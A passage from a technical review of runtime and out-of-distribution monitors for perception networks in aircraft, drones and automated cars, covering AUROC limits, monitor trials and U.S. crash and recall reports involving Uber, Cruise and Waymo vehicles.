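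When the networks were trained on a tenth of the images, the Mahalanobis distance beat the softmax score on only 7 pairs and ODIN on only 3, probably because computing the distance requires estimating a large covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data.

They also built two artificial examples to show that such reversals don't depend on implementation details. In the first, the unfamiliar points lie far from all the training data and from the boundary between the classes. The classifier is extremely confident about them, so the softmax score has an AUROC of 0, while a distance score has an AUROC of 1. In the second, the unfamiliar points lie close to the boundary, near a few stray training points, and the softmax score has an AUROC of 1 while the distance score has 0.325. Which score is better depends on where the threat lies, which is unknown for an unforeseen threat.

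Zhang, Yang and colleagues extended the comparison to about 40 methods and found no single winner. These are the AUROCs of five scores, all computed on networks with ordinary training:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
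| Distance to nearest training images | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH (removes small internal values first) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

Among the 20 scores of this type, ASH ranked 16th for near threats on CIFAR-10 and first on ImageNet. Distance to the nearest training images ranked first on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it did worse against near threats than the softmax score from 2016. An assessor should not give much weight to the gap between near and far threats on ImageNet, because *OpenOOD v1.5* sorted those threats into near and far by how hard they were to detect.

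Later tests have not ranked the methods consistently. *RankOOD* (2025) presents a new method that ranked second on near threats and third on far ones. In the same comparison, an older method, G-ODIN, was the worst on near threats for every dataset, although *OpenOOD v1.5* reports an AUROC of 0.96 for it on far threats for CIFAR-10.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores and found some regularity behind the changes. For ordinary errors on familiar images, simple output probabilities worked best. On convolutional networks (the classic design for images), the energy score and the largest logit did well against threats that resembled the familiar images, and scores based on the geometry of the internal values improved as the threats became less similar. On a vision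 transformer, a newer design, scores based on reconstructing the internal values from their usual patterns were among the best at every level of similarity. A designer who knew how unfamiliar the next threat would be could use these results to choose a score. Without that knowledge, the designer has to choose between a monitor for ordinary errors and one for strange inputs, or run several and accept more false alarms.

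Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict, without any threat examples, which monitors would work well, using measurements of how tightly a network clusters its training images. They learned the relation on one convolutional design and applied it to another, where it produced shortlists of about eight scores. Compared with always using the strongest single score, using the best score on each shortlist reduced the gap to the best possible choice by 55% to 80%, but identifying that best score requires examples of the threat. On ImageNet networks and vision transformers, random shortlists of the same length did about as well.

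### Objects that the network overlooks

A car or drone uses an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object it finds and labels the box. Dario and colleagues note that researchers designed most OOD monitors for classification, which gives the whole image one label, and only a few for object detection. Dang and colleagues named object detection as a next step for their threshold experiment. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) shows that published AUROCs for this task need careful interpretation.

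In the standard test, researchers train a detector on certain classes and run it on images that supposedly contain none of them. They count every box it draws there as an error and measure how well the monitor separates these boxes from boxes on normal images. Montoya and colleagues found people, one of the trained classes, in many of the supposedly unfamiliar images. Some correct boxes therefore counted as errors, and monitors scored higher for rejecting them.

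The other, more serious fault is that a monitor of this kind scores boxes, so it has nothing to score when the detector misses an object. In one set of images, a detector trained on driving scenes drew no boxes in 59% of them, and the AUROC covers only the rest. If the detector missed a camel on the road but labeled a bush as a car, the test would give the monitor full credit for rejecting the "car", even though the vehicle would hit the camel.

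Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images and used labels for the unknown objects to count how many the detector found, overlooked or mistook for a known class. The detector found unknown objects more easily when they resembled known ones, but it also mislabeled them more often. Far threats, which differ greatly from the known classes, are usually easier for a monitor to catch in classification, but in object detection the detector is more likely to overlook them, which leaves the monitor with nothing to check.

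### What a published AUROC can support

An AUROC does put some limit on the miss rate, though usually a weak one. As *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) sets out, it is the average recall over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Let $A$ be the AUROC, $a$ the false alarm rate at the chosen threshold and $m$ the miss rate there. Recall never falls as the false alarm rate rises, so it is at most $1-m$ for false alarm rates below $a$, and it cannot exceed 1 for the rest. Hence $A \le a(1-m) + (1-a)$, which gives

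$$m \le \frac{1-A}{a}$$

These are the highest miss rates compatible with some typical values:

| AUROC | At 20% false alarms | At 5% false alarms | At 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| 0.999 | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

Real monitors usually do better than this worst case. In the FGSM example, the worst-case miss rate at a 31.9% false-alarm rate is 48%, while the actual miss rate was 9.1%. But at the 0.003% false-alarm rate needed for one false alarm an hour, even an AUROC of 0.999 puts no limit on the miss rate.

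The limit also holds only for the images in the test. If the researchers compared unfamiliar images with familiar ones, $m$ is the share of unfamiliar images the monitor accepts, which may be quite different from the share of wrong outputs it accepts. The published figure sets no limit for a new threat or for the same network after retraining.

An assessor can still use an AUROC to compare two monitors on the same network and threat, or to rule out a monitor that does badly on threats the system is sure to meet. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) similarly argues that developers can use test data to compare learned monitors, but not to get an absolute detection rate for inputs outside the intended scope.

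The paper contrasts this with a check whose effect engineers can estimate. Suppose a network is intended for German roads, half of all out-of-scope uses happen because the car has left Germany, and a location check catches 99% of those. The check then detects at least 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses, even if it detects none of the other half.

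## Trials of monitors on runway, road and drone tasks

This kind of location check monitors the ODD. Dario and colleagues built an ODD monitor for their runway detector, added two monitors of other kinds, and measured what each contributed.

### Three monitors on one runway detector

The images came from LARD, a public collection of runway pictures generated with Google Earth Studio. Only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images fell inside the ODD's limits on position and attitude, so Dario and colleagues discarded the rest. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and kept 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. Pictures of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have put near-copies of the training images into the validation set.

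An image has to pass the three monitors in series. The first checks the aircraft's position and attitude. The second compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges with those of the training images. The network then runs, and the third, a box monitor like that of Henzinger and colleagues, checks the network's internal values for each runway it has marked. Dario and colleagues took every limit from the specification or the training images and used no examples of threats. The results of the threshold experiment by Dang and colleagues would support this choice.

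The trials used three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* to score the monitors. Let $S$ be a score for how safe the system is after an output, and $M$ a score for how well it performs its task. The subscript $f$ stands for the network alone, $f,m$ for the network with its monitor, and $f^*$ for a network that never errs. $E$ is the average over all inputs.

$$\text{safety gain} = E[S_{f,m} - S_f]$$

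$$\text{residual hazard} = E[S_{f^*} - S_{f,m}]$$

$$\text{availability cost} = E[M_f - M_{f,m}]$$

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored network. Dario and colleagues judged each image separately, which turns the averages into simple shares of the $n$ test images:

$$SG = \frac{\text{wrong outputs rejected}}{n} \qquad RH = \frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{n} \qquad AC = \frac{\text{correct outputs rejected}}{n}$$

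An output counted as wrong if the network overlooked the runway or drew a box that matched it poorly. The normal test set had 2,212 images of 79 new runways, and the network was wrong on 20.2% of them. The last two columns of this table follow from the published figures:

| Monitor | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Network errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
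| ODD check | 0.156 | 0.159 | 21% | 23% |
| Image check | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19% | 20% |
| Box monitor | 0.162 | 0.066 | 11% | 20% |
| All three | 0.105 | 0.311 | 41% | 48% |

Together the three monitors nearly halved the residual hazard, but they wrongly rejected 31% of all images. That is a poor trade-off, because rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, compared with the 48% that the monitors caught.

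Only the box monitor clearly beat chance on these images. The ODD check did not, because the network was wrong nearly as often inside the ODD (20% of images) as outside it (22%). Limits at the outermost 1% would reject 1% to 4% of the training images. The image check rejected a far larger share of these images, probably because the new runways look different from the 22 in the training set.

### The same images with noise, fog and blur

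For a second experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. They left the position data unchanged, so the ODD check could not help. These are the results for the image check alone at medium strength:

| Corruption | Hazard without monitor | Residual hazard | Miss rate | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.451 | 0.005 | 1% | 98% |
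| Defocus blur | 0.421 | 0.000 | 0% | 100% |
| Fog | 0.261 | 0.062 | 24% | 79% |
| Noise | 0.600 | 0.000 | 0% | 100% |
| Frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.327 | 85% | 19% |

Strong noise made the network wrong on 82% of the images. The image check caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. In strong fog, the check rejected 95% of the images, although the network was still right on 71% of them.

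Under medium frosted blur, the image check rejected 19% of the images, the same share as without corruption. Adding the box monitor reduced the residual hazard from 0.327 to 0.275, still most of the original 0.386. Frosted blur imitates a view through frosted glass by moving pixels to nearby positions. This probably leaves all four image properties close to their usual values, while defocus blur removes edges and so triggers the check.

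At medium strength, the miss rate was 85% for this corruption but averaged 6% across the other four. If the engineers had tested only those four, an assessor might reasonably have expected a rate near 6% for the next camera fault. Frosted blur and defocus blur are both standard image corruptions, and an unforeseen threat could differ from the tested ones much more than these two differ from each other.

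Under strong noise, the box monitor missed 94% of the errors. One likely reason is that it has nothing to check when the network marks no runway. Montoya and colleagues found the same gap in monitors for other object detectors.

Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images because such images are rare in practice, but they conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical systems. At 10 images a second, the three monitors would needlessly reject about three normal images every second.

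### An ODD monitor on a real drone

ODD monitoring did much better in a flight trial at the German Aerospace Center. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which used a network that detects people on the landing pad of an air taxi. A six-rotor drone stood in for the air taxi and mannequins for the people. The monitor, which follows EASA's objectives for the ODD, accepts images taken from a height of 20 to 50 metres, at up to 10 metres per second, with the camera within 10 degrees of vertical and the drone inside a geofence. The team based these limits on the training data and engineering judgement.

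The drone made twelve flights, and on several the team deliberately broke the limits by flying at 80 metres or at 15 metres per second, or by tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The flights produced 6,993 images. The team labelled a random 587 of them, which showed 684 mannequins.

| | Mannequins found | Detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 51% | 74% |
| Images inside the ODD | 87% | 96% |

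The runway network did almost as well on images outside the ODD as on those inside, so the two sets evidently differed less than images of people taken from 40 and 80 metres. A person occupies far fewer pixels from 80 metres than from 40.

The flights outside the ODD broke exactly the limits that the monitor checks, so the result supports the choice of limits more than it tests the monitor against unanticipated hazards. Torens and colleagues also do not report how many correct detections the monitor would have discarded. Inside the ODD, the network still missed 13% of the mannequins, all in images that the ODD check accepts.

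The geofence offers some protection against unforeseen threats by reducing the number of unfamiliar objects the drone is likely to meet. It kept the drone over a uniform airfield, away from trees, streets and cars. It cannot, however, recognise an unfamiliar object.

For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Of the four image properties that Dario and colleagues later adopted, only the amount of edges changed clearly. It was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without, so any threshold between those values would have caught every blurred image. Torens and colleagues had chosen the four properties after interviewing experts on machine perception. So even a team that sets its thresholds without any examples of a threat can still depend on what experts expected to go wrong.

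In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta (2025) plan to continue this work by simulating rain, snow and fog and by generating scenarios at the edges of the ODD.

### Ordinary streets in other places

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) tested a monitor on three networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. All three were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of images from cities in and near Germany. Henriksson and colleagues then ran them on images that other teams had taken in other places with other cameras, without adding artificial faults. The monitor computed a Mahalanobis distance for each pixel and rejected pixels that were too far from the training values.

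They set two sample requirements. The risk, which measures how badly the predicted regions match the true ones, could be at most 15%, and the monitor had to accept at least 50% of the pixels. This is the share of pixels each network could keep while meeting the risk limit:

| Test images | Best network | Worst network |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new images | 99% | 98% |
| KITTI-360 validation set (Karlsruhe) | 93% | 46% |
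| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 43% | 0.01% |
| BDD100K (United States) | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| BDD100K (Israel) | 0.2% | 0.01% |

On the American images, the monitor had to reject more than 99% of the pixels to reduce the risk to 15%. For some networks, a stricter threshold increased the risk because the monitor rejected too many correct pixels.

These figures also reflect a best case for the threshold. Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds across each image's range of distances, which they say is infeasible on a moving car. However, the comparison puts the networks at a disadvantage, because A2D2 uses finer categories than Cityscapes and some BDD100K cameras do not face forward. Part of the measured risk therefore comes from differences in labelling and camera position. Even so, the new images show ordinary traffic, and any car maker would foresee a change of country or camera.

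### When the fallback counts

The results so far cover only the monitors' alarms. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, also scored what would happen after an alarm. They studied a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. A network labels each pixel of a camera image, and the software proposes circular landing zones without roads, cars or buildings. The network works on a lower-resolution image to save time. The monitor then runs the same network on each proposed zone at full resolution and rejects the zone if any forbidden pixel appears. If it rejects every zone, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

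The test used 70 images, first unchanged and then with five kinds of artificial fault. On the unchanged images, the monitor missed 18% of the unsafe zones and rejected 11% of the safe ones. In fog it missed 34%.

With motion blur, the monitor had its lowest miss rate, 6%, but also its smallest safety gain. It rejected half of the safe zones, and such false alarms can reduce safety because they often leave the drone to land in a worse zone or use its parachute, possibly above a road. The safety gain, which compares the final landing spots with and without the monitor, was 0.026 with blur and 0.144 on unchanged images. When a fault shifted some of the pixels, adding two more checks cut the miss rate from 31% to 18%, but also cut the safety gain from 0.134 to 0.053.

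Guerin and colleagues conclude that existing monitors are not yet robust enough to ensure the safety of such systems. An earlier version, *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), found that the monitor could discard large areas of road that the network had overlooked, but missed many regions containing roads.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* tests a monitor that can stop a simulated car. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes if its network detects a person in the danger zone. The monitor also stops the car if image contrast falls too low or if detections appear implausibly from one frame to the next. The team ran 53 simulations with twelve kinds of image fault, such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

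| How the team judged the monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network errors, frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Judged frame by frame, the monitor removed three quarters of the hazard with little loss of availability. On the simulated road, it prevented half of the accidents but reduced availability by 80%. Any alarm in this simulation stops the car permanently, so one false alarm early in a drive loses all the later frames. A real car could drive on after a false alarm, but unlike the simulated car, it could not stop instantly. The accident figure is also uncertain, because only about eight of the 53 simulations involved an accident.

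### Monitors built from written rules

Engineers build the FAME monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* from a written requirement, without training it on images. They write the requirement in a formal language for signals that change over time, and a program turns it into a monitor. The tested rule covers any object that the network classifies as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. While the object stays in that area, the network must detect it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

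The test took place in a driving simulator. FAME raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, so the true rate is no more than 3.6% of such scenarios, with 95% confidence. Another 100 scenarios, with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, produced 31 failures, and FAME caught 29 of them. In one scenario, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the network's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, low sun made the network lose a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames.

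The team counted a failure whenever the network broke the same requirement that the monitor checks, so the high detection rate mainly shows that the monitor applies its rule correctly. It gives little evidence about dangerous errors that the rule doesn't cover.

The rule could catch a threat that its designers never imagined if the threat makes the network's confidence fluctuate or makes a tracked pedestrian disappear from its output. The rule doesn't depend on the cause, so it would work just as well for a strange reflection as for glare. But it applies only after the network has recognised a pedestrian, so it would miss someone in an unusual costume whom the network classifies as a statue from the first frame.

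Both missed failures were of this kind, with the network confidently labelling a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue. The paper proposes a new rule that no real pedestrian may receive the label "statue". A simulator records which objects are real pedestrians, but a car would need another reliable source of that information, such as a second sensor, to apply the rule. The paper acknowledges that FAME cannot protect against "unknown unknowns" that no rule covers.

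The corner check by Valentin and colleagues also uses a written rule, but a less specific one, which is that the corners must fit some possible aircraft position. Designers set the threshold from the statistical distribution that the mismatch should follow when the network works normally, so they need no examples of threats. The check relies on the network estimating its own uncertainty accurately, and it becomes less sensitive if those estimates are too large.

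To test the check, Valentin and colleagues took the network's outputs on normal images and moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres, the error they had already seen. The altered outputs were clearly separate from the normal ones. This test covers only one large error, and smaller ones may go undetected. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) therefore adds a second safeguard, borrowed from satellite navigation, in which the system calculates a limit on its position error during flight.

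### How the trials chose their threats

| Trial | Threats | Threshold set without them? | Fallback tested in a closed loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway detector | Five artificial corruptions | Yes | No |
| Runway corners | One known error, reproduced | Yes | No |
| People on landing pad | Flights outside the ODD, tape on lens | Yes for the ODD limits; blur analysed afterwards | No |
| Street scenes | Other places and cameras | No, tried on each test image | No |
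| Emergency landing | Five artificial faults | Main monitor needs none | Landing spot scored, but no flight |
| Simulated pedestrian | Twelve artificial faults | Fixed beforehand | Yes, with instant braking |
| FAME | Rain, fog, glare, hidden pedestrians | No, tuned partly on edge cases | No |

In almost every trial, the researchers who built or selected the monitor also chose its threats. The main exception is the street scenes, where the images had been collected by other teams for their own purposes. The monitor did worst there. One comparison cannot establish a rule, especially when the labelling differed, but it is a reason to have someone else choose the test threats.

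*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm to search a driving simulator for situations in which its monitor is wrong, then retrains the monitor on them. At a false alarm rate of 5% per frame, the monitor's recall was 15 and 24 percentage points higher than the best competitor's in two scenarios. The search can find situations that no engineer listed, but only ones the simulator can produce. Once the monitor has trained on these situations, they are no longer unforeseen, so measuring its miss rate on new threats requires situations that the search never used.

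Monitors have not yet been tested with a working fallback on real vehicles. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) reports that a monitor for automated cars reliably identified unfamiliar scenes, but the assessment was qualitative, and the paper leaves the fallback and public-road tests for later. Torens and colleagues flew a real drone, but their monitor was not yet connected to the autopilot, a step they list as future work.

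## Accidents and operating records

Automated cars on public roads already have fallbacks, and official reports describe how some of these cars responded to unplanned events. The cases here come from the United States, where the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of accidents and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and oversees recalls. Both federal agencies publish their findings.

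### A woman with a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the labels and predictions that followed:

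| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

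Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement. As a result, for more than four seconds it predicted no collision with her as she walked into the car's path. It could predict a crossing outside a crosswalk only for an object it had consistently labelled as a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one. No sensor or computer reported a fault, but the NTSB found that the design made no allowance for jaywalking.

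The car had a check that worked much like a runtime monitor. It was set to trigger when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking, and it triggered 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber had worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, the software then held back the brakes for one second while it verified the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator during that second. She had been looking down towards her phone and looked up only about a second before impact.

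By the end of that second, even the hardest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent the crash. The system was designed not to brake fully just to reduce the speed of an impact, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the check triggered would have cut the impact speed to about 18 miles per hour, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force.

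Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

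### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. Almost immediately, it moved again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Exponent found no hardware or software fault. The car tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle correctly until the other vehicle hit her. After that it tracked her only intermittently, and it braked for an unidentified object in its lane. When the car hit her, its laser scanners detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and registered a side impact.

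That error determined which fallback the car used. It was programmed to stay where it was after a frontal impact with a person, but to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact like this one. The car was already in that lane, but the software did not register this because a lane edge was mislabelled in its map.

A check on the wheels ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's motion until one rear wheel moved differently from the others, and this mismatch triggered a stop. Without the check, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres. Like the drone monitor that measures the distance to a boundary, the check responded to a physical effect and did not depend on recognising a person. But it triggered about four seconds after the car had started moving again, and the car took another three seconds to stop.

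Such a fallback aims for what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects that the term means only a stable stop, and that moving the car to reach it can add risk. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision an "insane hypothetical". Koopman answers that a robotaxi has to respond reasonably to accidents that other people start. He recommends that after a collision, the car wait for remote staff before it moves. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving.

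### Driving past school buses

In most American states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In September 2025, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began to stop or slow for these buses and then drive on.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to two parts of the software. An older function kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With both in place, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus and should move on. The safety analysis had evidently not covered this combination. The report mentions no runtime monitor that rejected the decision. It says that no collision occurred and that the functions for avoiding people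 kept working.

Waymo updated all 3,067 cars by 17 November, but the incidents continued. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Waiting for remote staff, as Koopman advises, is therefore not always enough, even when the system flags its own uncertainty, as it did this time. But waiting would probably have prevented the dragging in San Francisco.

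NHTSA is now investigating whether the update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

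### Floods and closed motorways in 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. It had detected the hazard correctly, but slowing down was not a strong enough response. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) of 3,791 cars, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood.

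Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars driving into construction zones. Cars that share software tend to fail in clusters, as these did. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into motorway construction zones six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

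### Could an OOD monitor have caught these?

None of the reports gives the score that an OOD monitor would have assigned, so the last column of this table is inference.

| Case | What was unanticipated | Could an OOD monitor have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | A familiar person and a familiar bicycle in an unplanned combination | Possibly, but the one-second delay might still have held back the brakes |
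| Cruise, first impact | A person thrown from another car | Possibly, but with under a second to act |
| Cruise, dragging | A harmful fallback | Only if an alarm could block the pullover |
| Waymo, school buses | Two software functions in an unplanned combination | Probably not |
| Waymo, flood | A response too weak for a threat the car had detected | An alarm would have added little |
| Waymo, closed ramps | Signs the software did not recognise | Perhaps, if the signs were unfamiliar |

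A simpler monitor that slowed the car whenever the label of an object near its path kept changing would have had a better chance in Tempe, because it would not have had to identify the object. The label began to alternate 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 70 metres away and needed about 30 metres to stop, braking at 7 metres per second squared. Such a monitor would also have raised false alarms, which were the reason for Uber's delay. For the buses, a written rule against moving off while a stop arm is out would have been enough, if the car detected the arm.

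An earlier recall is the clearest candidate for a failure caused by unfamiliar input. NHTSA lists 1,212 Waymo cars whose software could let them collide with chains, gates and similar barriers. But if the network missed a thin chain, an OOD monitor that scores detected objects would have had nothing to check. Montoya and colleagues found this gap in tests of object detectors.

No accident report follows when a monitor rejects an unfamiliar input and the car stops safely, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often OOD monitors help. They do show that detection alone is not enough, because in the flood, in Austin and in Tempe, an alarm or a sign of uncertainty came before the wrong response.

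### What regulators collect

Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of cars with automated driving systems. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). But companies can leave important details out of their reports. Koopman points out that Cruise's first two reports on the San Francisco crash did not mention the dragging.

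Regulators also use reports from the public and the news. NHTSA opened its investigation of Cruise after two crash reports, and also identified two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The school bus investigation began with a news report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. The opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists no reports from the manufacturer because there had been no crash. NHTSA still judged it likely that similar incidents had happened before, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

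In the mid-2010s, California began collecting disengagement reports, in which companies testing automated cars listed the occasions when the system gave up control or the test driver took over for safety. A takeover without a prior alarm is the closest thing in public records to a missed detection by a monitor, because a human noticed an error that the car's own checks did not catch. But drivers also take over as a precaution, and companies decide for themselves which takeovers were necessary. Drivers can also react too late, as in the Tempe crash, where the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. This evidence is no longer available once a company removes the driver.

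Recall reports describe a defect, its risk and the events that led to the recall. Waymo's three reports do not include the threshold, alarm count or miss rate of any monitor. After two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance, the NTSB called for requirements to record crash data and send automatic crash notifications. Such requirements would improve the evidence about crashes, but not about hazards that a monitor misses without a crash resulting.

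### Why misses leave no trace

When a monitor rejects an output, it can log the alarm, and engineers can check later whether the network was wrong. But the log looks the same whether an accepted output was correct or wrong, so engineers can find a miss only if something else exposes it, such as a crash, a witness or another sensor.

Suppose a network makes 10,000 dangerous errors in a year and the monitor rejects 9,000 of them. If one in 100 of the 1,000 it accepts leads to a reported incident, the company records 9,000 catches and 10 misses. The miss rate calculated from these records is about 0.1%, but the true rate is 10%.

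False alarms are easier to notice than misses because the car brakes. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* concerns unexpected braking, including braking for wrongly perceived risks, which could cause a car behind to hit the Cruise vehicle. A company that adjusts its alarm threshold in response to visible incidents may therefore reduce false alarms while increasing unnoticed misses.

The school bus incidents were discovered because Austin's buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm. Education Week (2026) reports that the school district had documented 23 incidents with Waymo cars by late January 2026. Few other road users carry a camera to record the mistakes cars make near them.

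### Running a second system silently

A second system that processes the same scene but does not control the car can help expose wrong outputs that the monitor accepted. The car saves the recording for review whenever the two systems disagree. This method cannot expose errors that both systems make. If the second system makes the same mistake in 30 of every 100 wrong outputs that the monitor accepted, reviewers can find at most the other 70.

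In a published simulation of the Tempe crash, Volvo varied the pedestrian's speed and angle in 20 ways and calculated what its own emergency braking would have done. The car avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking steadily in a straight line, so the real system might have done worse. If Uber had run Volvo's system during testing without letting it brake, the two companies' systems would not have conflicted over the brakes, but their radars might still have interfered with each other.

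Reviewing disagreements between systems is a problem in a large fleet. If two systems disagree on one image in 10,000, a car that takes 10 images a second produces 3.6 disagreements an hour, and 3,000 cars driving 12 hours a day produce about 130,000 a day. Engineers have to choose which ones to review, and they may discard the strange ones.

### Auditing accepted outputs

Engineers can also have people check a random sample of accepted outputs, which requires no second system or list of threats. Torens and colleagues did something similar in their landing-pad trial, where a labelled random sample showed that the network had missed mannequins inside the ODD.

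That worked because errors were common. To support a claim that no more than one accepted output in 100,000 is wrong, the rule of three requires people to check about 300,000 independent outputs without finding an error. At ten seconds each, this takes more than 800 hours. Engineers can find errors faster by checking more of the outputs that scored close to the threshold, as long as they correct for the uneven sampling. But a wrong output about a new threat can score far from the threshold, so part of the sample should remain random.

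Once engineers discover a problem, they can search old recordings to estimate how common it is. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the faulty response could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven just over five million miles when the crash happened. The chance of at least one such collision by then was about 39% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower rate, so the crash fits the higher rate better. This kind of search does not look for undiscovered problems.

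Two independent records of the same kind of event can be used to estimate how many events appear in neither. Suppose bus cameras record 20 illegal passes, the company's logs show 15, and 12 appear in both. The logs then contain 12 of the 20 camera-recorded passes, or 60%. If they contain the same share of all passes, the total is 15 / 0.6 = 25, and two passes appear in neither record. The estimate is too low if the passes that are easier for cameras to record are also easier for the company's software to flag.

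### Reporting near misses

NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation near misses for the US aviation regulator since the 1970s. NHTSA's standing order, by contrast, covers only crashes, so it does not require a report when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

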